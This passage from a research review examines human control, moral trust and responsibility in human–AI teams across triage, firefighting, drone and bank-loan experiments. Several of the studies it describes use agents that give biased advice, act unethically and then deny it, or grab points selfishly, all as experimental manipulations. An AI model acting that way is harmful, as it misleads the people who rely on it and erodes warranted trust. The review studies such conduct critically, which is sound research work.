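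Yet the designs had no significant effect on how much control participants said they had, or on how content they were with the team's decisions. With about 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result is still surprising, since people had no influence on the autonomous agent's decisions once it had started. One reason may be that two of the four statements about control were only about whether care had been appropriate or well distributed.

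The measure of moral control, meaning people's ability to make the team follow their own values, failed. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and averaged −0.02 without an agent, 0.12 with decision support, −0.22 with shared work and −0.14 with the autonomous agent. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the overall average did not differ significantly from zero. If the measure had worked, the autonomous agent should have scored well, because the agent's formula included each participant's stated values.

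Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the way they asked about values. A few abstract questions may not make people think deeply about whom they would save, and participants may have had no firm views on characteristics such as marital status. The scoring seems at least as much to blame, because it included every decision even though the researchers wanted to know how people would choose between patients with equal medical needs. If a participant favoured married people but sent a married patient home, the decision was scored as conflicting with those values, even if the patient had only mild symptoms and did not need a bed.

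Van den Bosch and colleagues set out to measure three components of meaningful human control, but only compliance with guidelines differed between team designs, and they call compliance a weak sign of control. Their tests support less than their abstract claims. It says that participants "were able to exercise more control" with decision support and shared work, and that the measures could detect effects of team design on meaningful human control.

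The abstract also states that participants felt more engaged when they had an active role. The evidence for this is how much they liked the task and what several of them told the experimenter. In the conclusion, the researchers treat liking, believability and moral load as evidence that their measures of subjective control are sensitive, although the direct questions about control showed no effect. They add that people are more likely to be discontent with an autonomous agent's decisions. Contentment was lowest in the autonomous agent's round, but the difference was not significant.

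The task's design let people intervene more when they made decisions themselves, so the study did not need to measure this.

### Whether people who keep every decision can correct the agent

In a pandemic triage task, participants who received biased advice from an agent did not correct for the bias, even though they made every decision themselves. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (van der Stigchel, 2021) reports the study, in which the agent gave some participants sound advice and others biased advice, without explanations. The result matters because decision support leaves every decision with the person, which ought to make it the safest design on the view that people should make the morally sensitive decisions. The later article *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the study as exploratory and concludes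 more cautiously that people may not have enough control to correct a biased agent.

Doctors respond to advice too. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients from their records, then showed them an AI system's estimate. The AI shifted their estimates of mortality by about 30% on average, according to the life sciences platform LISAvienna. This shift helps if the AI is right, but a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should worry that they move towards its answer so readily.

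People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and others with any source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without them. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the difficulty lay in how people and models interacted rather than in the models' medical knowledge.

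The accuracy of people's triage decisions also depends on the tool they use. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that laypeople judged how urgently they needed care more accurately with a good symptom-checking app than alone, but not with ChatGPT. They often ignored incorrect advice, especially from ChatGPT. Even with the app, they were less accurate than the app itself.

In these two studies of the public, the machine did better alone than with a person making the final decision. But the triage agents of 2021 were simple enough for people to improve on. How much a person adds therefore depends on how good the agent is. A hospital cannot infer from a 2021 result whether its doctors would improve on a much more capable system.

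### Whether less autonomy is better

Compliance with the guidelines was best when people and agents shared the work, followed by decision support, the autonomous agent and people working alone, with no significant difference between the last two. Teams therefore did not always make better decisions when the agent decided less. Giving the agent more decisions was associated with better compliance up to a point, but compliance was worse when the agent made all of them.

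People working alone had no help from the agent, so comparing that design with the others does not isolate the effect of autonomy. Comparing decision support with shared work is fairer, because the person had an agent in both, but in shared work the agent made some of the decisions itself. Compliance was higher with shared work and survival was probably higher with decision support, so even in this comparison neither design was clearly better.

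This gives some support to dynamic task allocation. The agent in the 2025 study passed patients back to the person when the patients' scores were within half a point of each other, and warned the person when it could not give a patient the care their score called for, so it left many of the hard choices to the person. The autonomous agent used the same formula and did much worse. This suggests that people improved the decisions by choosing which patients the agent handled and taking over the difficult ones, unless the patients in the shared round were easier.

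But the health professionals' experience shows that doctors who share beds with an agent have to follow its work closely, even when they trust it. They keep the hardest decisions, but each bed the agent fills is one they can no longer use. An officer who shares decisions with a firefighting robot can usually consider one victim without worrying about what the robot does with another. Reserving some beds for the doctors' own patients might make the doctors' work easier, though a patient could then die while a reserved bed stood empty.

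## What moral trust in an agent depends on

People in the firefighting experiment had slightly less moral trust in the more autonomous agent, but a larger experiment with simulated drones found no effect of autonomy on trust. Studies show more consistently that people lose trust in an agent that behaves unethically. An agent's conduct therefore seems to affect moral trust more than the number of decisions it makes, but each of these studies varied only one of the two, so nobody has compared their effects directly.

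### How the questionnaire separates moral from capacity trust

Both experiments used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, whose development Malle and Ullman (2023) describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. They gave people 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put you at risk. The answers fitted four groups (reliable, capable, ethical and sincere) better than the two they had expected. When other participants sorted 32 words into these four groups, between 51% and 88% agreed on where the best examples belonged.

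The version that Ullman and Malle (2019) published in *MDMT* has four items for each group. The capacity score averages the "reliable" and "capable" items, which include "consistent" and "meticulous". The moral score averages the "ethical" and "sincere" items, which include "has integrity" and "authentic". A later version adds benevolence, with words such as "kind". *Mortal vs. Machine* presents a rival scale that leaves out benevolence on the grounds that current robots cannot have genuine goodwill.

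People who score an agent highly on one group of words tend to score it highly on the others. Malle and Ullman report correlations often above 0.5, and statistical analyses usually find only two factors, performance and morality. This supports reporting moral and capacity trust separately, but gives less reason to distinguish an agent's ethics from its sincerity. Specific information can still change one score more than the others. In one experiment, information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score the most.

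Someone who answers that "sincere" "does not fit" a robot thinks sincerity is the wrong thing to ask about, whereas a rating of 0 means they think the robot is not at all sincere. Malle and Ullman report that people answer "does not fit" more often for simpler robots, especially for the moral words.

Because the average leaves these answers out, it can hide how many of the words a person rejected. Suppose one officer rates a robot 5 on all eight moral words, and another rates it 5 for "respectable" and "principled" but rejects the other six. Both have a moral trust score of 5, though the second officer barely thinks of the robot in moral terms. An average score means little unless researchers also report how many people rejected each word.

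Autonomy could also affect these rejections. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people generally attribute more agency to language models than to simple voice assistants, and even more to systems with greater autonomy. If an agent's autonomy makes people more willing to apply moral words to it, the average rating may not show this.

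### When an expert advises and when it decides

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the responses of 428 people who acted as drone operators in an online simulation. Some had to shoot down a drone carrying a bomb towards a football stadium, and others had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Participants had 30 seconds to choose one of three locations.

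In one of the rescues, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first is the most likely to succeed, but the second saves more people on average (about 44, compared with 28). In half of the decisions, an expert favoured the option most likely to succeed, and in the other half the one with the best average result. The expert never favoured a clearly bad option.

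Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. For some participants, both experts gave advice and the participant decided. For others, both experts decided and the participant could veto the decision. The instructions told everyone that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

| Measure | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust, mean from 0 to 7 | 5.00 | 4.46 |
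| Capacity trust, mean from 0 to 7 | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Overall trust, mean from 0 to 7 | 5.11 | 5.36 |
| Average number of people who rejected each moral word | 44.5 | 120.8 |
| Average number of people who rejected each capacity word | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Moral responsibility for collateral damage, mean from 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.64 |

People considered the AI expert more capable and the human expert more ethical and sincere, and all of these differences are statistically significant. For a typical moral word, more than a quarter of people thought the word did not fit the AI at all.

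The AI's higher overall trust score is partly a result of how the score is calculated. If someone rejects the moral words, their overall score depends mostly on capacity, where the AI did well. A simple average of the moral and capacity scores is about 5.1 for both experts.

The AI's moral trust score may also be too low. After allowing for the rejected words, scores of 4.46 and 5.66 should give an overall score of about 5.2, not 5.36. The AI's moral scores also varied almost twice as much as the human expert's. One possible explanation is that the calculation gave a score of 0 to people who rejected every moral word, although Tolmeijer and colleagues describe leaving rejected words out. If so, people who were willing to judge the AI morally may have trusted it about as much as the human. Other researchers could check this using the study's published data.

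Whether the expert advised or decided had no detectable effect on overall, moral or capacity trust. It also had no detectable effect on how responsible participants held themselves, the human expert, the AI or the AI's seller. There was an effect for the AI's programmer, but it depended on the scenario and the order of the experts, and the average ratings were nearly identical (3.69 when the AI advised and 3.70 when it decided). Participants held themselves about equally responsible whether the expert was a human or an AI.

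Autonomy also had no significant effect on how often people went along with the expert (*p* = 0.068). But the estimate is compatible with anything from almost no difference to a doubling of the odds, so the experiment does not rule out an effect.

### Why the drone and firefighting results differ

Autonomy meant something different in the two experiments. In the drone simulation, participants always saw the expert's choice and could change it before it took effect. More autonomy only meant that the expert's choice would go ahead unless the participant objected. Tolmeijer and colleagues call this change subtle and expect that removing the human from the decision could have a larger effect.

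The more autonomous firefighting agent asked humans to make far fewer decisions, and it made some decisions itself that people had said they were uncomfortable leaving to a machine. Participants could therefore object to what the agent did as well as to its level of autonomy. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform, but when an agent sends an email by itself, the user has to judge both whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all.

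The studies also differed in what participants could compare. Each firefighting participant worked with both a more and a less autonomous agent, while each drone operator experienced only one level of autonomy. The drone operators then rated the human and the AI side by side, which probably drew their attention to the difference between people and machines.

Finally, the drone experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one in the firefighting experiment, where Verhagen and colleagues found a difference in moral trust of 0.37 points. Moral trust in the AI varied so much among the drone operators that a real difference of that size would have had less than a 50% chance of being statistically significant. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that autonomy has at most a modest effect on moral trust when the agent behaves well and a person can still intervene.

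Other research does not settle whether autonomy raises or lowers trust. Gall and Stanton (2024) cite a review of 24 studies in which people trusted agents more when the agents had more autonomy.

### Appearance, rank and role

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton analysed how 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone with advice from AI teammates. Some teammates had a human face and voice, and others had a machine-like picture and were silent. Each teammate wore one, two or three stars to show its rank, while the participant always had two. No teammate could act without the participant, and all made mistakes at the same rate.

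Gall and Stanton counted each accepted recommendation as a sign of trust. Among the highest-ranked teammates, the odds that people accepted a recommendation were 31% lower for the machine-like teammate than for the human-like one. Among human-like teammates, the odds were 53% higher for the low-ranked one than for the high-ranked one, the opposite of what Gall and Stanton had expected. Participants also blamed the high-ranked human-like teammate more for problems, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale.

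The result for rank is doubtful. The number of stars made no detectable difference to whether participants rated a teammate as a leader or a follower, so they may not have perceived the ranks as intended. The analysis also treats more than 8,000 responses from 31 people as if they were independent. Ignoring a recommendation counted as distrust, even if the participant was just too busy to respond.

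People can accept advice without morally trusting the adviser, as a field study of US military cadets illustrates. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 cadets worked for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of these 30 changed their answer again.

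The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the person, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by 20 percentage points or more. No group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some of the cadets who changed their minds might have done so anyway.

Tossell and colleagues analysed the cadets' written explanations rather than measuring trust with a questionnaire. Several cadets doubted that the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a human adviser sometimes rejected the advice, but none questioned whether the adviser was capable of moral reasoning. A moral argument can persuade people even if they don't trust its source, so the number who follow an agent's advice is a poor measure of moral trust.

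People can also respond better to an agent because of its role. In the first study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 259 people read about a company that used either an AI or a human to check that its shoes were made ethically. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes, with an average rating of 4.88, compared with 4.53 for the human. Perhaps people are comfortable with a machine that enforces moral rules because it does not have to choose them. But willingness to buy shoes is only indirect evidence of trust, and we can infer little from it about whether people would let the same machine decide on a rescue.

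### How trust changes after an agent acts unethically

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming* (Textor, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied how people respond when an AI teammate does something clearly wrong, which the agents in the firefighting and drone experiments never did. Participants read scenarios in which the AI recommended actions that followed or violated ethical principles. Violations affected both how ethical participants considered the AI and how much they trusted it. The kind of violation affected how ethical the AI seemed but not how much participants trusted it, which suggests that people may lose trust in an agent without weighing exactly what it did wrong.

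*Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an autonomous teammate's ethical conduct affects trust. Forty teams of two people and an autonomous teammate completed three missions. In every mission the teammate did something ethical or unethical, and then apologised or denied it. Unethical actions considerably reduced trust in both the teammate and the team as a whole, and neither apologies nor denials restored it. The teams' scores did not suffer, so people were not simply reacting to a worse result.

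*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes a search game designed to test whether a moral failure damages trust more than an equally harmful mistake. An incompetent robot collects an object that loses the team 100 points, while a selfish robot collects one that loses the team the same amount but earns the robot 100 points for itself. Because the team's loss is the same, any difference in trust should come from the robot's apparent motive. The paper reports that the selfish robot had a significant effect on trust in an early online version, but it mostly presents a plan for further research.

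People may also judge an agent's misconduct by how mature they think it is. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who compared their role with a developing machine to that of a parent. They would feel responsible for its behaviour. They might not lose trust in it over an unethical action while it was still learning, but probably would once they considered it mature. Autonomy may matter most here, since people who give an agent more autonomy because they think it is ready may forgive its mistakes less easily.

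### When moral trust is warranted

Trust is warranted if the agent deserves it and the person has good reason to think so. The questionnaire measures only what people believe about the agent, so a manipulative agent that sounded candid could score higher for moral trust than an honest one with a clumsy manner.

*Beyond the algorithm* discusses an account by the philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, in which being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. An AI's obligations come from what its designers intended it to do and from the functions it has acquired through a history of success. On this account, a firefighting robot designed to hand over sensitive decisions is trustworthy in that respect only if it reliably does so, including in situations that have not come up yet. It does not need to feel goodwill towards the victims. A fire brigade would have to test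 the robot to find out whether it is trustworthy, since officers' ratings could be high just because nothing has gone wrong.

Some of the differences in trust described above are hard to justify by the agents' performance. The teammates in Gall and Stanton's study were equally accurate, so a human face and voice gave people no good reason to accept more advice. Tolmeijer and colleagues kept the human's and the AI's decisions equal in quality, yet people considered the AI more capable. Participants may have drawn on what they knew about people and machines in general, but nothing in the task showed that the AI was better.

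Losing trust after an unethical action is easier to justify, because the action is evidence of what the agent might do again. In an experiment by Schelble and colleagues, an AI teammate's apologies did not restore trust, and the researchers see a need for better ways to repair it. But the apologies' failure may be a good thing, because an apology that restored trust without changing the agent's behaviour would make people less safe.

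The lower moral trust in the more autonomous firefighting agent may also be warranted, given the decisions it made itself, though perhaps not for the many participants who noticed no difference between the agents. A brigade could check whether its officers' trust depends on the right things by having them train with two simulated robots, one of which makes some rescue decisions that it should leave to them. If the officers trusted both robots equally, their ratings would not help the brigade choose between them.

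## How the agent's autonomy changes the responsibility people feel and assign

People who oversee a drone feel less responsible for a crash if an AI has left them only one action to choose. But when a team makes a harmful mistake, people hold a human member more responsible if their partner was an AI rather than another human. These results are compatible because the drone experiment removed people's options, while the team studies replaced a human colleague with an AI. Neither directly tested whether people feel more responsible when an agent makes fewer decisions.

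### When an AI leaves only one action

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 online participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone flying by itself. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem such as a low battery or strong wind. Ten seconds later the video stopped and the screen showed six actions, such as landing or flying higher. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

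In the first nine rounds, one of the available actions always saved the drone, so participants who had only one action just had to accept it. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". They also rated how responsible the system and its developer were.

The table shows how the group with one action differed from the others. The statistic *H* compares the ranked answers of the four groups. Dividing *H* by 273 (one less than the number of participants) gives the share of the variation in ranks that the groups account for.

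| Measure | With only one action | *H* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | Lower | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | Lower | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having understood or foreseen the crash | Lower | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | Different from the group with six actions | 11.35 | 4% |
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | More | 128.88 | 47% |
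| Time taken to decide | Shorter | 28.79 | 11% |

Participants always pressed the button themselves, so the AI never formally made a decision. But when it left them only one action, it had in effect decided, and they could only approve or refuse. This group refused 22 times in about 700 decisions, at least twice as often as any other group.

Whether participants chose from two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt or how well they decided. One reason may be how the researchers selected the actions. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that the smaller sets contained the correct action and the ones people had chosen most often in a previous study. Going from six actions to two therefore removed mainly actions that few people would have picked, and left a choice between the correct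 action and a tempting wrong one.

The earlier report also found that people with only one action felt less autonomous and considered the work less meaningful, and that both effects grew over the ten rounds. Among participants with a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Feeling autonomous could help people perform, or doing well could make them feel more autonomous.

The 2026 paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract states that participants' judgements of the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. This is true of the developer, but the results section reports a significant effect for the AI (*p* < 0.01). Faas and colleagues write that ratings of the AI "varied more" with one action than with six, although their test compares the ratings' level, not their spread. They do not say which group held the AI more responsible. If it was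 the group with one action, those participants assigned the AI some of the responsibility they did not feel themselves. If it was the group with six, the participants with one action thought that neither they nor the AI was very responsible, which is closer to a responsibility gap.

The timing of the questions is also a problem. Participants with more actions crashed more drones in the first nine rounds, and the questionnaire came only after the tenth. It asked about "the crash of the drone", but some participants may have been thinking of earlier crashes that really were their fault. The group with one action had few such crashes to remember, so part of the difference between groups could come from these earlier crashes rather than from the number of actions available.

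If the ratings do refer to the final crash, participants with several actions felt more responsible for it, even though no choice in the final round could have prevented it. Feeling responsible therefore seems to depend on whether people *think* they have a meaningful choice, whereas Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible only when they actually have one.

This complicates Faas and colleagues' advice that designers may remove bad actions as long as the overseer keeps a meaningful choice. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer a pseudo-choice instead. A second button that does nothing might well make an overseer feel responsible again without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues also point out that accuracy improved only when participants had no choice left, and question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. However, that improvement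 depended on the AI being right in all of the first nine rounds.

### Military decisions made with an AI's advice

People can also feel less responsible when they keep all their options and an AI only advises them. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. A radar grid showed groups of ten allies and sometimes one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability between 10% and 50% depending on their distance. With 20 allies at a 30% risk, an attack would kill six of them on average, so fewer allies would die if the cadet held fire. Attacking was the better choice with ten allies at the same risk, because it would kill three on average instead of five.

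Each cadet completed three blocks of 45 trials. In one block they had only a basic aid that marked the area around the enemy. In the other two they had the same aid plus either a scale of the risk to allies or a recommendation on whether to attack. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

The average rating was 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The risk scale and the recommendation both lowered the rating significantly compared with the basic aid, but the difference between the two was not quite significant (*p* = 0.065).

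Salatino and colleagues call these three levels of system autonomy. But the cadets made every decision at all three, so the system had no autonomy by the usual definition. The cadets felt less responsible for their decisions when the system did more of the analysis.

The proportion of attacks did not differ significantly between the blocks, and cadets chose the option with the fewest expected losses in 94%, 93% and 96% of trials. Even the lowest responsibility rating was well towards the "entirely responsible" end of the scale. Each rating covered a whole block, in which 30 of the 45 trials had an obvious answer, so the ratings are weak evidence about responsibility for the hard decisions.

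In a later experiment, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 cadets and officers decide whether to launch drone strikes that could harm civilians, allies or infrastructure. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, an AI advised them in some blocks, and they rated their responsibility after every decision. The average rating was 69.11 with the AI and 75.22 without it. It was 70.82 with 4 seconds and 73.26 with 15. Both differences are statistically significant, but the one for the AI is only about 3% of the scale.

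The direction of the advice does not seem to matter much. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), by the same research group, one AI favoured attacking and another favoured restraint. Both influenced cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases, and cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than without one.

*Split-Second Decisions* describes an experiment with cadets and officers in which some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. People were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable suggestions when the AI helped them. They felt less responsible overall when working with the AI, but seemed to adjust this feeling when it made a mistake. If that holds more widely, people may feel less responsible mainly when the advice seems sound. The experiment closely resembles the one with 36 participants and may share some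 of them, so it may not be independent evidence.

Advice does not always weaken people's feeling that a decision is theirs. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who saw an AI's moral reasoning described it in interviews as a guide to the "correct" answer, but did not feel they had given up their agency. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". Perhaps people can feel that a decision is their own and still feel less responsible for it, or perhaps cadets think about responsibility differently because they work in a chain of command.

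There is less evidence on how responsibility changes when the agent decides rather than advises. Health professionals in the 2021 triage study felt slightly less responsible when they shared patients with an agent than when it only advised them, while Tolmeijer and colleagues found no such effect when their expert made decisions that people could veto. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of drone operators, performance was better and workload lower when the drone acted with the operator's consent, or acted unless the operator vetoed it, than when it only advised or did nothing. But stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent, possibly because operators were still ultimately responsible for choices that the drone now made. One operator complained of "not having any control and just reviewing".

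### What time estimates show about the sense of agency

Ratings of responsibility may reflect what people think they ought to say. A cadet might claim full responsibility because officers are supposed to. Researchers therefore also use indirect measures of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing something through one's own action.

They usually do this through *intentional binding*, people's tendency to judge the time between an action and its effect to be shorter when they acted voluntarily. In the grid experiment, a tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the cadets confirmed a decision, and they estimated the delay. The true delay averaged 500 milliseconds, but their estimates averaged about 381 milliseconds in the morally difficult trials and about 353 in the easy ones, so binding was stronger in the easy trials.

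The level of support had no detectable effect on these estimates, even though the cadets' stated responsibility fell by 25 points. Salatino and colleagues had expected both binding and stated responsibility to fall, because an earlier flight simulation had found weaker binding with more automation. They had also expected binding to be stronger in the morally difficult trials, but it was weaker. In the later experiment with the aggressive and cautious AIs, it was stronger in the difficult trials.

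Other results are just as hard to combine. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes a study in which people reported less control and responsibility when a virtual partner could also act, while their binding became stronger. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give to a computer. This matters for supervised autonomy, because a person may know that a robot carried out their order and still not feel that they did it themselves.

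Intentional binding is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how responsible they feel. It may measure something closer to the bodily experience of acting, and a cadet absorbed in a dilemma may judge time differently for reasons unrelated to agency.

### When an AI replaces a human colleague

The team studies are mainly about how people divide responsibility after a mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processes bank loans. Some read about a human employee working with an AI system, and others about two human employees. An internal investigation then found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but the scenario did not say which member had caused it.

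Participants divided responsibility between the two using sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more responsibility for the employee. In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged somebody else.

| Study and error | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | One's own | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
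| 2: falsified financial information | Another person's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
| 2: filing error | Another person's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
| 3: loans that clients could not repay | One's own | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| 4: discrimination | Another person's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |
| 4: discrimination | One's own | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The paper's summary table gives 14.17 for the falsified information, but the text gives 13.17, which also fits its regression. The seriousness of the error made no detectable difference. Participants assigned about as much responsibility to the employee for a filing error that caused some overtime as for falsifying clients' finances.

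People who imagined having an AI partner took only about half of the responsibility, and slightly less than half in the first study. Those who imagined a human partner took less than half every time. Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people took more responsibility themselves when they had an AI to blame, but these people still passed about half of the blame to the AI, which was less than they would have passed to a colleague. Accepting blame also had no consequences for them, since they were reading about an imaginary bank. An employee who might lose their job could answer differently.

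People also disagreed much more about who was responsible when the partner was an AI. For the falsified information, the standard deviation was 22.68 with an AI partner and 10.79 with a human one. Most people probably put the slider near the middle when both partners were human. One manager might therefore blame an employee with an AI partner for nearly everything, while another might blame the machine.

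On the slider, giving less responsibility to the AI means giving more to the human, even if the participant does not consider the human any more responsible. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything has to move the slider all the way to the employee. The labels in the first study ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which comes closer to asking about the employee alone, and the effect there was the smallest of the six.

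Participants in the loan studies also could not assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's developer. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* (Sheir, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) found in interviews that people's trust depended above all on whether developers were accountable for what their systems did. If participants in the loan studies had been able to choose the developer, they might have assigned it some of the responsibility they gave to the employee.

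### Whether perceived autonomy explains the difference

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. A mechanic who follows orders seems less responsible than the executive who gives them. An AI works within its code, training data and instructions, so people may see it as carrying out a task and its human partner as the one who could have questioned the result.

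They tested this in the second study with six more sliders about which team member had more autonomy. The employee averaged about 71 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the effect on responsibility went through this perception:

- Having an AI partner raised the employee's perceived autonomy by 17.62 points.
- Each extra point of perceived autonomy went with 0.30 points more responsibility.
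- Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of 5.33 points.

The total effect was 12.15 points, so perceived autonomy accounts for about 44% of it, and 6.82 points remain unexplained.

This analysis cannot show that perceived autonomy caused the difference. The researchers changed the partner but did not separately change how autonomous it seemed. Participants also rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have rated the employee as more autonomous to justify it. Both sets of questions used the same kind of slider, so participants who tend to favour one end would produce a correlation between the two sets of answers.

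Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they take responsibility to compensate. The third study found no sign of this. The other was that people think an AI lacks the mental abilities that responsibility requires. Participants in the fourth study did rate the AI lower on these abilities, but their ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. The method somewhat favours the autonomy explanation, because participants rated mental abilities for the partner alone, on a seven-point scale, rather than on a slider between the two partners.

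The researchers did not preregister the studies, so readers cannot check whether they planned the analyses in advance. The main effect was consistent across four studies, which makes it less likely to be an artifact of how the data were analyzed. The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker because it comes from one study.

If the explanation is right, people should assign less responsibility to a human whose AI partner appears more autonomous. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if an organisation gave the AI broad authority, but they did not test this. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise some evidence that appearances matter, from an experiment by Petersen and Almor on an AI that causes harm through its advice. Some participants read that "Dr. AI advised" somebody, while others read that somebody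 had used the AI system to advise. The wording changed how people assigned responsibility, especially among those with little experience of such systems.

### Studies in which people blame the machine more

Other research has mixed findings on whether people blame machines less than humans. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, people blamed AI advisers more than human advisers. Gall and Stanton cite one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly.

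They also cite a study of a military dilemma in which a drone strike would prevent a possible terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Whether people blame the human or the machine more may therefore depend on the decision made.

A lack of autonomy might even increase blame. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* found that people attributed less moral agency to AI drivers than to human ones, and suggests that this could lead people to condemn the AI more strongly. According to the account by Nyilasy and colleagues, it would lead people to hold the AI less responsible. Both could be true, because people can condemn using a machine to make a decision without holding the machine responsible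 for that decision.

Many of these studies compare a human and a machine that act separately. In the loan studies, the human and the machine shared one task and participants had to divide the responsibility between them, so the human's power to question or overrule the machine is more relevant.

### How the findings fit together

Responsibility seems to fall when an AI joins someone who would otherwise decide alone, as with the cadets, and to rise when an AI replaces a human colleague, as in the loan studies. An AI may take over some of a person's responsibility, but less than another person would. That would explain both results, though no experiment has yet compared working alone, with an AI and with a human on the same task.

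The drone experiment fits the same idea. People with only one available action felt less responsible, as we would expect if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. The table arranges the two studies by how much choice the person had and how autonomous the agent seemed.

| | The agent seems to have little autonomy | The agent seems to have a lot of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The person has a real choice | Faas and colleagues: two, four or six actions. Nyilasy and colleagues: an AI partner | Nyilasy and colleagues: a human partner. With an AI: empty |
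| The person has no real choice | Faas and colleagues: one action | Empty |

Faas and colleagues compared the two rows, and Nyilasy and colleagues compared the two columns. The places in the table are approximate because Faas and colleagues did not measure how autonomous their AI seemed, and an AI that rules out five of six actions might seem quite autonomous. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not say what the employee could decide, so participants had to imagine it.

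Neither study included an AI that people regarded as highly autonomous, so neither tested, for example, the case of an officer who can only approve the decisions of a robot that appears to think for itself. If responsibility depends on how free each appears to be, the officer should feel little of it and observers should assign much of it to the robot. But Elish's account of operators who absorb the blame suggests that observers would still put most of the blame on the officer, even if the officer felt little responsibility.

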